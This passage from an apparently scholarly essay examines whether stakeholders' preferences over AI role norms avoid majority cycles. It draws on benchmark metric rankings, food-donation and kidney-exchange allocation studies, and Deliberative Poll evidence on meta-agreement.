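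The result also depends on how people combine the settings. Suppose they judged a combination by adding up its gaps from their ideal on each setting, instead of by straight-line distance. The nurse and the safety officer would then be 6 and 12 steps from (10, 8). These distances add up to 18, which is also the distance between their ideals, so no combination can be closer to both ideals than (10, 8) is. The same check works for the other two pairs, so (10, 8) would beat or tie with every alternative, and voting on each setting separately would select it.

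Deciding settings separately makes most sense when preferences are separable, meaning that a person's preferences over one setting do not depend on the level of another. Suppose the system can mark doubtful entries with symbols and print a key. Everyone likes having both best, having neither second, and having only one of them least. If the system starts with neither, nobody will vote to add symbols without a key, or a key without symbols, so the hospital keeps neither even though everyone would prefer both. Voting in sequence could solve this if people who vote for symbols expect the key to follow, but the outcome then depends on what they expect.

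Separability is not always enough either. Suppose the hospital votes on whether summaries should include family history, test images and treatment costs. Each stakeholder gains one point from each of two items and loses three points from the other:

| Item | Physician | Nurse | Safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Test images | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Treatment costs | −3 | +1 | +1 |

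Each item wins by two votes to one, whatever the hospital decides about the others. But including all three leaves everyone a point worse off than including none. If people may vote on whole packages, majorities will add the items one by one, and then everyone will vote to remove all three, which completes a cycle.

### AI models ranked by several metrics

*Beyond Arrow* measures how often several criteria for one task produce an orderly profile. The options are AI models, and the voters are metrics that each rank the models by their scores. The data come from a benchmark that tests language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Most of the models date from 2023 and early 2024.

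The researchers used six metrics. Four count correct answers in slightly different ways, for instance by allowing extra text around an answer, and the other two measure running time and output length. They paired each of 83 sets of models, 60 of them chosen at random, with each of the 42 possible sets of three to six metrics. This gave 3,486 settings, and they tested each one on all 57 subjects.

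| Condition that holds on all 57 subjects | Accuracy metrics only (415 settings) | Time or length included (3,071 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| No two rankings differ on more than one pair | 79.3% | 4.3% |

The accuracy metrics measure nearly the same thing, so their rankings barely differ. Tie-breaking may also partly explain the 99.0%. The main analysis broke every tie alphabetically, which pushes tied metrics towards the same ranking. When the researchers broke ties at random for each metric, the share of all 3,486 settings that were single-peaked on every subject fell from 40.9% to 30.3%, but the share of individual profiles that were single-peaked stayed near 70%.

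The mix of metrics matters even when their number is fixed at three. These percentages refer to profiles on individual subjects:

| Accuracy metrics | Efficiency metrics (time, length) | Majority ranking is transitive | Profile is single-peaked | Profile is group-separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.9% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 80.8% | 39.8% | 53.6% |

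In the middle row, two nearly identical accuracy metrics outvote the efficiency metric whenever they agree, so the majority ranking mostly follows accuracy rather than balancing it against efficiency. Only the bottom row combines three clearly different criteria, and majorities there fail to produce a transitive ranking in about one profile in five.

One cycle occurred on formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. A wider search that included other metrics found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. It counted a subject if any three models cycled under any three metrics, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not how often a given comparison produces one.

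A profile can be single-peaked even when each criterion ranks a different model first. This happened with accuracy, time and length on questions about human ageing, where GPT-4 beat both alternatives. The researchers found 760 profiles in which these three metrics ranked different models first, and 256 of them met at least one of the three conditions.

A comparison with random rankings shows how much of this order comes from the metrics. With three metrics, the figures were:

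| Number of models | Single-peaked: benchmark | Single-peaked: random | Transitive: benchmark | Transitive: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% | 80.0% | 14.2% |

With only three models, even random rankings are usually orderly, so a high success rate means little. With more models, the benchmark's rankings are far more orderly than random ones, but single-peakedness becomes uncommon. Majority rankings are often transitive even without single-peakedness.

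Two other collections of tests, which compare general machine-learning methods, gave weaker results. The first, PMLB, ranked six methods by accuracy and two measures of robustness. Only 7 of its 63 datasets were single-peaked, although 51 had a transitive majority ranking and 60 had a Condorcet winner. The second, OpenML, ranked seven methods by accuracy, training time and running time on test data. None of its 80 datasets was single-peaked, and 4 were group-separable. Half had a transitive majority ranking, and 61 (76%) had a Condorcet winner. Three random rankings of seven options also produce a Condorcet winner 76% of the time, so on this measure the OpenML rankings were no more orderly than random ones.

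### From metrics to people

The theorems apply to any set of rankings, whether they come from metrics or people. Every setting in the benchmark used the same task, answering multiple-choice questions. Yet profiles were almost always single-peaked with accuracy metrics, and much less often once time or length counted. The narrowness of the task therefore cannot explain the difference, but the settings also differed in how closely their criteria agreed.

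The percentages themselves do not carry over to stakeholders. A metric behaves like a person who cares about one criterion and nothing else, whereas most people care about several. Even if the criteria's own rankings are single-peaked, those of people who weigh the criteria may not be. Suppose the hospital's three norms have these scores:

| Norm | Completeness | Brevity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
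| A | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 |

By completeness alone, the ranking is A, B, C. By brevity it is C, B, A, and by caution it is B, A, C. No criterion puts B last, so the profile of criteria is single-peaked. Now take three people:

- The physician cares only about completeness and ranks A, B, C.
- The nurse gives equal weight to completeness and brevity. The totals are 2.5 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so the nurse ranks C, A, B.
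- The safety officer puts two thirds of the weight on caution and one third on brevity. B then gets 3, C gets 2 and A gets about 0.7, for a ranking of B, C, A.

Their majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A hospital that checked only whether its criteria were single-peaked would miss this cycle.

The number of voters also matters, and a role may have thousands of stakeholders. In the benchmark, the share of single-peaked profiles fell from 77% with three metrics to 39% with six, partly because every set of five or six metrics included time or length.

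When there is no Condorcet winner, *Beyond Arrow* recommends shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. On OpenML, this narrowed the choice for 18 of the 19 datasets with no Condorcet winner. If accuracy is the main goal, the paper suggests choosing the most accurate model on the shortlist. A hospital could shortlist norms in the same way, but choosing from the shortlist would be harder because its stakeholders disagree about which criterion should come first.

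## Roles that divide benefits and burdens among stakeholders

Some AI systems only divide something scarce, such as donated food, clinic appointments or donor organs. Few roles seem narrower, yet stakeholders' preferences conflict more plainly here than in any other role. When stakeholders judge a division by what they get from it, that single criterion is enough to produce a majority cycle, whereas the hospital example in the previous section, where everyone agreed on the scores, required three.

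### Three claimants and a fixed supply

Suppose an AI system divides 100 crates of donated food among three pantries each week. The candidate norms are three standing splits:

| Split | Pantry 1 | Pantry 2 | Pantry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Each pantry wants as many crates as it can get, so pantry 1 ranks the splits A, C, B, pantry 2 ranks them B, A, C, and pantry 3 ranks them C, B, A. Pantries 1 and 2 prefer A to C, pantries 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and pantries 2 and 3 prefer B to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Value restriction fails because each split is best for one pantry, middle for another and worst for the third.

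The pantries don't dispute any facts, and each judges a split by the number of crates it would receive. They still have no common axis, because each pantry looks only at its own column of the table.

Even an equal split, with 33⅓ crates for each pantry, would lose to A, B and C, since each of these gives two pantries at least 40. Every possible split loses to some other, because taking all the crates from a pantry that has some and sharing them among the rest leaves every other pantry with more. That change wins by two votes to one with three pantries, and by 99 to 1 with 100. Requiring a larger majority therefore doesn't make any split stable unless the rule requires unanimity. Under unanimity, no split that hands out all the food can be changed, because some pantry would get less.

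The designer could guarantee each pantry 30 crates. That would keep any pantry from going without, but the pantries could still divide the remaining 10 crates 6, 4 and 0 in the same three ways, so the cycle would return, though over fewer crates.

With only two claimants, the role has a single setting, and preferences are single-peaked because one claimant always wants it higher and the other always wants it lower. If the claimants are two groups of different sizes, majorities don't cycle, but the larger group can vote itself everything, which is unfair.

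### Appointments, organs and burdens

Appointments produce the same kind of cycle. If five patients all want the earliest possible slot, moving the person at the front of the queue to the back moves the other four up a place, so four of the five vote for the change. After five such votes, the queue is back in its original order.

Majorities don't cycle when the items being divided are identical and nobody needs more than one. Suppose two equally suitable kidneys become available and five patients each need one. Switching from one pair of recipients to another creates as many losers as winners, and the remaining patients are indifferent. Every vote between two pairs is therefore a tie, so majority voting can't choose between them.

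If the table instead showed a burden, such as miles of driving for three volunteers, each would rank the splits in the opposite order, and the cycle would run the other way. But if the volunteers can propose any division of the 100 miles, the divisions that give all the driving to one person never lose a majority vote. Any change from such a division helps only that person and hurts at least one other. Every other division loses to one of these, so majority voting settles only on the most unequal divisions.

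### Ranking principles instead of shares

One reply is that the role should admit only impartial reasons, which would exclude a pantry's concern for its own share. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) suggests a restriction of this kind for algorithms that stakeholders design together. Designers could keep out unacceptable opinions by limiting participants' input to what "public reason" allows, meaning principles that everyone accepts.

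Impartiality does remove the pantries' cycle. Someone who treats the three pantries alike has no basis for choosing among A, B and C, since each gives one pantry 60 crates, a second 40 and the third none. Anyone who values equality will prefer the equal split to all three.

There is some evidence that people can judge in this way. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) reports interviews with people connected with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food with organisations that can use it. Two recipient organisations near major grocery chains said they would accept a rule that gave them less of an advantage.

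Real pantries differ in need and in distance from donors, so even impartial stakeholders have to choose a principle. Suppose they agree that only need and distance matter and agree on how well each candidate rule serves both, but weigh the two differently. Their preferences are then single-crossing, as with the hospital's two criteria, so majorities cannot cycle. The reasons for their weights don't matter. A pantry close to the donors might stress distance out of self-interest, but this would not create a cycle as long as its ranking of all the rules fits some weight.

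A third principle can bring the cycle back. The Pittsburgh interviewers showed people three rules. The efficiency rule sends each donation to the nearest organisation. The equality rule draws an organisation at random with equal chances, and the need rule draws at random but favours organisations in greater need. Imagine three camps of equal size, all impartial:

| Camp | Ranking | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
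| Need-first | need, equality, efficiency | A random draw at least gives poor, distant areas a chance |
| Equality-first | equality, efficiency, need | Nobody can measure whose hunger matters most, but anyone can measure distance |
| Efficiency-first | efficiency, need, equality | Food should stay local, and only greater need justifies a longer drive |

Majorities prefer need to equality, equality to efficiency, and efficiency to need.

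Of five volunteers interviewed, three thought the equality rule fairest, one chose need and one chose efficiency. The volunteer who chose need objected that the efficiency rule would push out black neighbourhoods far from the donors. Some who favoured equality doubted that anyone could rank organisations by need. None of the donors preferred the equality rule. One supermarket donor liked to help locally but recognised that need was greater further away.

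The interviews don't establish that supporters of equality would rank efficiency above need. If they ranked need second instead, need would beat both other rules and there would be no cycle. Lee and colleagues did not collect full rankings of the three rules, so they could not test for cycles or value restriction.

Even the favourites alone show how much the choice of stakeholders matters. Equality would win among the five volunteers, because three of them put it first. All five pantry clients interviewed thought the need rule fairest, so need would win among them.

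Some people did not have a complete ranking. When the interviewers asked recipient organisations to rank the factors that might indicate need, such as budget or neighbourhood income, three declined. One participant did not know whether someone who had been hungry for 10 years should come before someone hungry for 10 weeks. A narrow role often helps people complete their rankings, but this one required the comparison they found hardest.

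### When claimants can tell which principle favours them

Stakeholders who are asked to vote on principles may still vote in their own interest. Suppose everyone can predict that serving the nearest pantry first will produce split A, serving the neediest first will produce B, and serving whoever has waited longest will produce C. A pantry that wants more food will rank the principles the same way it ranked the splits, so the cycle over splits becomes a cycle over principles.

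Lee and colleagues consider such manipulation very unlikely in their system, because each person's views affect many unpredictable decisions. This argument is convincing for a single donation but less so over a year, since a pantry knows its neighbourhood's poverty rate and roughly how far it is from the donors, and could guess which weights would bring it more food. They leave the question for a field test.

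### Food donations and virtual democracy

The *WeBuildAI* study went further than the interviews by having participants design an allocation algorithm for the same charity. The 23 participants were three staff members, six donors, and people from eight recipient organisations and six volunteer households. Fifteen of them completed every individual session.

Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. Each question described the organisations by factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers used the answers to fit a model of each participant's views, which scores an organisation by adding up its weighted factors. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who chose between the two, 10 preferred the fitted model. For each donation, every participant's model ranks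 the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the lowest or joint-lowest share. This is another sign that people can set their own position aside, although donors have less at stake than a pantry that needs the food.

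The models agreed on a good deal. All of them took account of both need and efficiency, and all favoured poorer areas over richer ones. The disagreements were of several kinds:

- Staff gave travel time and the time since the last donation much more weight than other factors. The other groups weighed most factors about equally.
- Some participants favoured larger organisations and others smaller ones, so they disagreed about which direction was better, not only about how much size mattered.
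- Volunteers differed among themselves. One model put most of its weight on travel time, while another weighed travel time and need equally.
- One staff member's handwritten rule favoured poor areas, but the model fitted to her answers stressed travel time. She kept the fitted model because she thought it reflected what mattered most in practice.

This is far from a population divided into hostile camps, but shared principles do not rule out a cycle. Models that weight three or more factors differently can still produce one, as the hospital's stakeholders did, and the Borda count would hide it. The main text of *WeBuildAI* reports no test for cycles, single-peakedness or value restriction. The researchers could have run one, because they applied all 23 models to 1,760 past donations, which gave them 23 complete rankings for each donation.

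In that simulation, the algorithm spread donations more evenly than the charity's staff had. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and 100 when one recipient gets everything, was 42 for the algorithm and 68 for the staff. The median trip was also shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. When a change improves on current practice in both respects, people can support it without agreeing on how to trade need against efficiency.

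However, some organisations would have received far fewer donations under the algorithm. Staff had given one organisation 59 donations in five months, while the algorithm gave no organisation more than 20. The conflict over shares remained, but the study asked participants which organisation should receive a donation, not how many donations they wanted for themselves.

*The Right to AI* (2025) cites *WeBuildAI* as evidence that participation can align an algorithm's decisions with local values. Even if it can, that doesn't show whether stakeholders' preferences are single-peaked or value-restricted.

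Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* why the system used a Borda count. Virtual democracy means predicting how each person would vote on a new case and counting the predicted votes. In the food project, the models correctly predicted about 90% of people's pairwise choices. The paper proves that, under a Borda count, such errors are unlikely to change the order of two options if their true scores are far enough apart. It also proves that rules which follow the majority ranking whenever one exists lack this kind of protection.

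The weakness affects even single-peaked profiles. Suppose 60 stakeholders rank pantry P first and pantry Q second, while the other 40 rank Q first and P last. Everyone ranks the remaining pantries in the same order. This profile is single-peaked with P at one end of the axis and Q next to it, and P beats Q by 60 votes to 40. Suppose also that the models reverse neighbouring pantries one time in five but never reverse pantries that are far apart in a ranking. About 12 of the 60 votes for P become votes for Q, so Q wins by 52 to 48. This error doesn't change the winner of a Borda count, but only because a Borda count puts Q first even when the predictions are perfect.

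Orderly preferences therefore guarantee less when a system predicts votes than when people cast them. Kahng and colleagues checked their result on simulated groups of 100 voters ranking 40 options, but did not test the charity's real stakeholders for cycles or domain conditions. They also describe an earlier system for self-driving cars in emergencies, which merged the views of 1.3 million people into one model. Almost all reasonable voting rules agree under that model, so it could not have revealed a cycle among those people.

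### Public priorities for kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used surveys from 2016 and 2017 to decide which patients should come first when several sets tie.

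They first asked 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which attributes ought and ought not to affect who gets a kidney. This puts the appeal to impartial reasons into practice by settling which reasons are admissible before anyone compares patients. There was some disagreement even at this stage, with 80 people naming age as something that ought to count and 10 as something that ought not to. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably made people mention it more often.

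Another 289 people then compared every pair of eight fictional patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The researchers pooled the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a score and uses the scores to predict how often people will choose one patient over another. Because everyone compared every pair, these scores put the patients in the same order as a Borda count.

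Freedman and colleagues report no test for cycles or domain conditions, but their published totals show that the 30-year-old light drinker with no other health problem was a Condorcet winner. This patient won 94.0% of comparisons. With a loss or tie in any of the seven majority contests, the figure would have been at most 92.9%, the average of six results of 100% and one of 50%. By the same arithmetic, the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission, who won 6.4%, lost to every other patient.

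Any cycle must therefore lie among the six patients in between. Three of them have only one disadvantage each: age, drinking or past cancer. People rank these three by which disadvantage they mind least, so all six orders are possible. The fitted scores imply that a clear majority would choose the patient with past cancer over the heavy drinker, and a smaller majority would choose the heavy drinker over the older patient. But a Bradley–Terry model would rank the three even if majority preferences cycled. Counting the votes on each of the 28 pairs of patients would show whether there is a cycle.

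In simulations, using these priorities left the share of patient–donor pairs who found a match at about 62% but changed which patients were matched. The highest-ranked kind of patient was matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. The survey respondents were judging other people's chances, but the role still divides a nearly fixed supply of matches among patients.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, reanalysed the same 289 people's answers and objected to reducing them to one set of scores, because their preferences varied greatly. Some had chosen the young heavy drinker over an otherwise identical light drinker. Freedman's method estimates how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Each time a patient–donor pair joins the exchange, the software draws a set of weights at random and uses it to rank the possible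 recipients of that donor's kidney.

In simulations, the method matched patients who placed higher on average in the sampled rankings. This comparison favours the method because matches are scored using the same kind of random draws that only the method takes into account. Freedman measured average rank and the proportion of each kind of patient matched, but neither measure tests for cycles.

A random draw can settle a choice that has no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues make a related suggestion about language models, that fairness may count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question. If the food charity chose split A, B or C with equal probability each week, each pantry would receive an average of 33⅓ crates a week. But the pantries would have to accept equal odds without a vote, because any two of them could vote for odds that raised their own expected shares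 at the expense of the third.

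## Whether role standards and discussion give people a common scale

In the food example, the pantries' cycle disappeared once everyone had to judge the splits impartially. A narrow role might have the same effect in other cases. People who judge only how well a norm would make a system do its job have to set some of their reasons aside, and they might place the norms on one scale using the reasons that remain. Discussion could help by showing people which scale the others are using. This is the most promising way for a narrow role to produce single-peaked preferences, and researchers have measured part of it in groups of real people.

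### Judging a system as one of its kind

The word "preference" covers several kinds of judgement, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate:

- A welfare preference concerns what is best for the person who holds it.
- An all-things-considered preference takes in everything that person cares about, including morality and the law.
- A goodness-of-a-kind judgement concerns how good something is as an example of its type, such as how well an answer follows the user's instructions.

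The same person can give different answers about what they want and what they think would be good. In a hypothetical example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, but they might oppose such a model once they consider the authors' rights. The wording of a question therefore affects which reasons people bring to it. If the forum asks its members which policy they want, they can answer for any reason, including a grudge against a moderator. If it asks which policy would make a good screening system, fewer reasons are relevant.

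However, the goodness-of-a-kind judgements in AI training are mostly about outputs. Raters compare two answers by a standard the developer has already chosen, whereas stakeholders who rank role norms are choosing the standard. To judge which norm serves the role best, stakeholders need to know what they think the role is for. One forum member may think a screening system exists to protect readers, and another may think it exists to keep discussion open. Both can sincerely answer the narrower question of which policy serves the role best and still rank the policies differently, because they disagree about the role's purpose.

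### Excluding some reasons

The philosopher Robert Goodin used the phrase "laundering preferences" for screening people's preferences before counting them. Screening could end the cycle in the forum. The leave-first group ranks labels last because a public verdict humiliates the author. Suppose the forum tells members to consider only how well a policy protects readers and how little it interferes with what they can read. Humiliation then doesn't count, and a label interferes less than removal, so the leave-first group should now rank leave, label, remove. That makes "label" the Condorcet winner.

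The forum gets this orderly profile partly by disregarding one group's objection, even though humiliation is a real harm and authors are stakeholders too. A forum can also control the reasons people give more easily than what they prefer, so members of that group may keep their ranking and look for an admissible argument to support it. They could say, for instance, that labels mislead readers into trusting every post without one.

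Excluding a reason can even create a cycle. Suppose members care most about their subscription fees and agree on how much each policy costs, so they all rank the policies from cheapest to most expensive. If the forum then rules that cost is irrelevant to good screening, members fall back on the reasons that produced the original cycle. A designer who excludes some reasons needs to know how people will rank the policies using the reasons that remain.

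### Meta-agreement in three steps

The philosopher Christian List gave the name meta-agreement to agreement on the dimension along which options differ, without agreement on which option is best. List and colleagues describe three steps by which it produces single-peaked preferences, using energy policy as an example:

1. People focus on the same dimension. They might come to see the choice of energy source as a trade-off between low cost and a clean environment.
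2. They place the options on that dimension in the same order. Coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner still and costs more again.
3. Each person picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind, gas, coal.

People can take these steps in conversation or by thinking on their own. Ottonelli and Porello (2012) explain in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that advocates of meta-agreement treat the choice of dimension as a question of values, the order of the options as a question of fact, and ranking by distance as a question of rationality.

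Jonathan Aldred used two examples to argue that sharing a dimension is not enough. People may agree that hair colour is what matters, but colours have no natural order from left to right. They may agree that hair length is what matters, but someone might prefer both very short and very long hair to anything in between. The usual reply to the second example is that this person is judging by something else, such as how cool a haircut looks.

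That reply fails for the hospital choosing a norm for summaries of patients' records. In the version with a poor outline, everyone accepted the same two criteria, completeness and brevity, and the three norms ranked in opposite orders on them. Yet someone who gave completeness a weight of 0.45 ranked headlines first, full summaries second and the outline last. This person used no hidden criterion and made no mistake. The outline was a bad compromise, and somebody could think the same of natural gas. Whether people rank options by distance therefore depends on how good the middle options are, as well as on people's rationality. The hospital avoided a majority cycle only because its stakeholders' preferences were single-crossing.

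### What a written norm can contribute

A designer could use a written role norm to encourage each step, but none of them is certain to follow.

| Step | What the designer can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on one dimension | State which considerations count | Three or more may count, or people may use others anyway |
| Order the options | Define the terms, give examples and publish test results | People may reject the definitions or disagree about untested options |
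| Rank by distance | Offer levels of one setting, with a useful level in the middle | Someone may think the middle level combines the faults of both ends |

Keeping to one dimension can be hard, as current standards for language models show. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that developers ask raters about helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. With three criteria, the hospital stakeholders' collective preferences formed a cycle even though the stakeholders accepted every score. Developers can train a separate model of each value and combine the results with weights that suit the context, but people can then disagree about the weights.

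Ottonelli and Porello point out that if everyone accepts a single standard and agrees on how the options measure up, everyone ranks the options identically. For people to disagree in a single-peaked way, they need two conflicting values, such as productivity and fairness, and they must agree that ordering the options by one value reverses their order by the other.

If people share a standard but disagree about the facts, they can still form a cycle. Suppose all the forum's members want whichever policy leaves the fewest readers misled, but they hold three different theories:

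- One group thinks stronger action works better, and ranks remove, label, leave.
- Another thinks labels teach readers to check claims, while removal drives them to worse websites. It ranks label, leave, remove.
- The last thinks that replies from other members correct a post best and that labels backfire by drawing attention to it. It ranks leave, remove, label.

The forum example produces a cycle again, even though everyone agrees on the goal. Ottonelli and Porello observe that many political debates have this form. A trial that counts how many readers believe the false claims under each policy might end the disagreement, just as a trial might settle the hospital's disputed scores.

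### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues tested whether discussion brings the preferences of real groups closer to single-peakedness. They used Deliberative Polls, in which researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and question panels of competing experts. At the end, they answer the original interview questions again.

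The data covered nine polls and thirteen issues, each with three to five options. Between 132 and 343 people took part in each poll. Six polls, commissioned by Texas electricity companies, asked how to meet demand for power, and three of these also asked people to rank broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. One poll concerned Australia's head of state and another the British monarchy. The last, in New Haven, Connecticut, covered the local airport and a proposal for towns to share property-tax revenue.

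The researchers sorted the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention they had already received. The table shows S, the largest share of people whose rankings fit one common axis. The last column adjusts for the number of options by rescaling S so that its minimum for strict rankings is 0 and its maximum is 1.

| Salience | Issues | Mean S before | Mean S after | Change | Adjusted change |
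|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 (electricity policies, revenue sharing) | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 | +0.212 |
| Moderate | 3 (electricity goals) | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 | +0.149 |
| High | 3 (airport, head of state, monarchy) | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 | −0.014 |
| All | 13 | 0.506 | 0.607 | +0.101 | +0.145 |

S rose on all ten issues of low or moderate salience. Nine of these increases would be statistically significant by the usual test, but the standard errors are rough because the sampling distribution of S is unknown.

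The participants did not generally come to agree on the best option. List and colleagues measured this kind of agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding up the squares. The index fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four issues. Revenue sharing shows how S can rise without it:

| First choice | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|
| Each town keeps its revenue | 43 | 23 |
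| Towns share by voluntary agreement | 14 | 51 |
| The state offers incentives to share | 48 | 44 |
| The state requires sharing | 15 | 12 |

First choices were about as scattered after the weekend as before, and the index fell only slightly, from 0.318 to 0.308. But S rose from 0.515 to 0.803, the largest gain on any issue.

S could also rise if people simply copied the rankings of politicians they support. To see whether learning played a part, the researchers took the ten issues for which they had enough factual questions and divided participants by how many of those questions each answered correctly at the end. S rose by 0.147 on average among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest. On the high-salience issues, it rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest. This is evidence against pure copying, but it doesn't prove that learning caused the gains,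 because people who finish a weekend well informed may differ from the rest in other ways.

The Australian poll shows how discussion can make a group's preferences less structured when the group is only partway through changing its scale. At first, the best-fitting axis had a directly elected president in the middle, between a president appointed by parliament and the Queen. By the end, it had the appointed president in the middle. S rose from 0.793 to 0.878 among the better informed but fell from 0.860 to 0.682 among the rest, many of whom apparently still ranked the options along the old axis.

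These polls are evidence that discussion can add structure to people's rankings, but it did not remove a cycle at the top of the group ranking in any of them, because every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation. S stayed well below 1, the only value that guarantees there is no cycle.

### The New Haven experiment

Participants in a Deliberative Poll also read the briefing materials and talk to friends before they arrive. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues isolated the effect of the organised discussions with an experiment in the New Haven poll. Eight randomly chosen small groups (68 people) discussed revenue sharing on Saturday morning and the airport in the afternoon. The other eight groups (64 people) discussed them in the opposite order. Everyone ranked the options at the first interview, after the morning session and at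 the end of the weekend.

| S for revenue sharing | First interview | After the morning session | End of weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue sharing first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Discussed the airport first | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

S jumped in whichever period a group discussed revenue sharing and otherwise changed little. Because the order was random, this is much better evidence that discussion caused the jump than a before-and-after comparison would be. The results for the second period are harder to interpret, because everyone discussed both issues again on Sunday.

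Throughout, the best axis for revenue sharing ran from no sharing to compulsory sharing. Discussion seems to have brought more people onto this obvious scale, which was already the most common. This suggests that a designer who wants discussion to help should offer norms that differ by degree. But List and colleagues also found gains on the electricity issues, where the options had no such natural order.

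The airport's options also had an obvious order: end passenger service, maintain it or expand it. Yet S for the whole sample rose only from 0.77 to 0.81. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

### Obscure roles and contested roles

Farrar and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect on salient issues. Good public debate may already have brought people close to the views they would hold if fully informed, or poor debate may have entrenched them far from those views.

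If good debate were the explanation, high-salience issues should start with much more structure than low-salience ones. Their starting mean S of 0.751 is weak evidence of this, because all three had only three options, which keeps S high whatever people think. On the adjusted scale, they started at about 0.27, compared with about 0.23 for low-salience issues. The low-salience issues then rose to 0.44, while the high-salience issues stayed near 0.25. Years of public attention had apparently not given people a common scale, and there was plenty of room for improvement. Entrenchment fits these figures better, although three issues are too few to settle the matter.

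Many AI roles are obscure, and few people have a firm opinion on, for example, how long an automated phone system should wait before passing a caller to a person. The polls suggest that a day or two of informed discussion could bring rankings of such norms noticeably closer to single-peaked. Obscure roles can still matter, since, as List and colleagues stress, many important issues attract little attention. But rankings on low-salience issues had little of this structure before the discussion, so a designer shouldn't assume people share a scale just because nobody has argued about the role yet.

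For a role that the public already argues about, such as moderating political posts, discussion may leave S unchanged, and may lower it among people who learn little. This can happen even when the role is narrow. The question about New Haven's airport was narrow, but about a fifth of participants still did not fit the best axis at the end of the weekend. The forum's system has an equally narrow task, and people already hold strong views on content moderation.

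None of these polls concerned AI, so applying their results to role norms is an extrapolation. A direct test could randomly assign half the stakeholders to rank the norms by overall preference and the other half to rank them by how well each norm would make the system perform its role. Both groups would rank all the norms before and after a discussion. Comparing S and the number of cycles between the groups, and before and after discussion, would separate the effect of the question from the effect of talking. The same measurements would suit discussions run by an AI mediator. A mediator might help people draft a statement that they all endorse without changing how they rank the norms, so counting endorsements can't replace measuring S.

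### Objections to meta-agreement

Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion may make preferences more single-peaked. They doubt that it does so through meta-agreement, and they would not want it to.

One objection is that meta-agreement is too demanding, because people have to give the same words the same meaning, see the same two values as opposed, and agree on the relevant facts about every option. Agreeing on a ranking for different reasons can be easier. Supporters of gender quotas, for example, have often backed the same policy while holding different ideas of equality. Forum members might likewise all rank "label" first, some to inform readers and others to spare authors from removal.

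Their other objections concern pluralism. Much of politics is argument about what "equality" or "sustainability" means, and meta-agreement requires people to stop arguing about that. Meta-agreement also turns differences into opposition between two poles, and it makes anyone whose ranking doesn't fit the axis look irrational, when the ranking may be the first sign that people understood the words differently.

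A narrow role weakens the objection about meaning. Hospital staff can agree to measure a summary's completeness by the number of findings it omits, even if they don't agree on what makes medical records complete in general. This argument is less convincing for words such as "harmful" or "fair".

Another reply is that majority voting doesn't need full meta-agreement. Value restriction holds if nobody ranks "label" last, whatever their reasons, and a high S makes a cycle less likely even if some people use a different scale. If this is right, there is still a practical case for discussion, but because people's reasons need not match, the designer can't infer the pattern from the role and has to collect people's rankings to check for it.

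### When discussion creates incoherence

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to test the view that rational discussion prevents incoherent group preferences. Simulated people rank the options and take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, the listeners may move towards the speaker's ranking. As Sahrani (2025) explains in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, each listener adopts the ranking r that minimises this quantity:

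√(b × (distance from r to own ranking)² + (1 − b) × (distance from r to announced ranking)²)

Here b is the listener's bias, the weight that this person gives to their own opinion.

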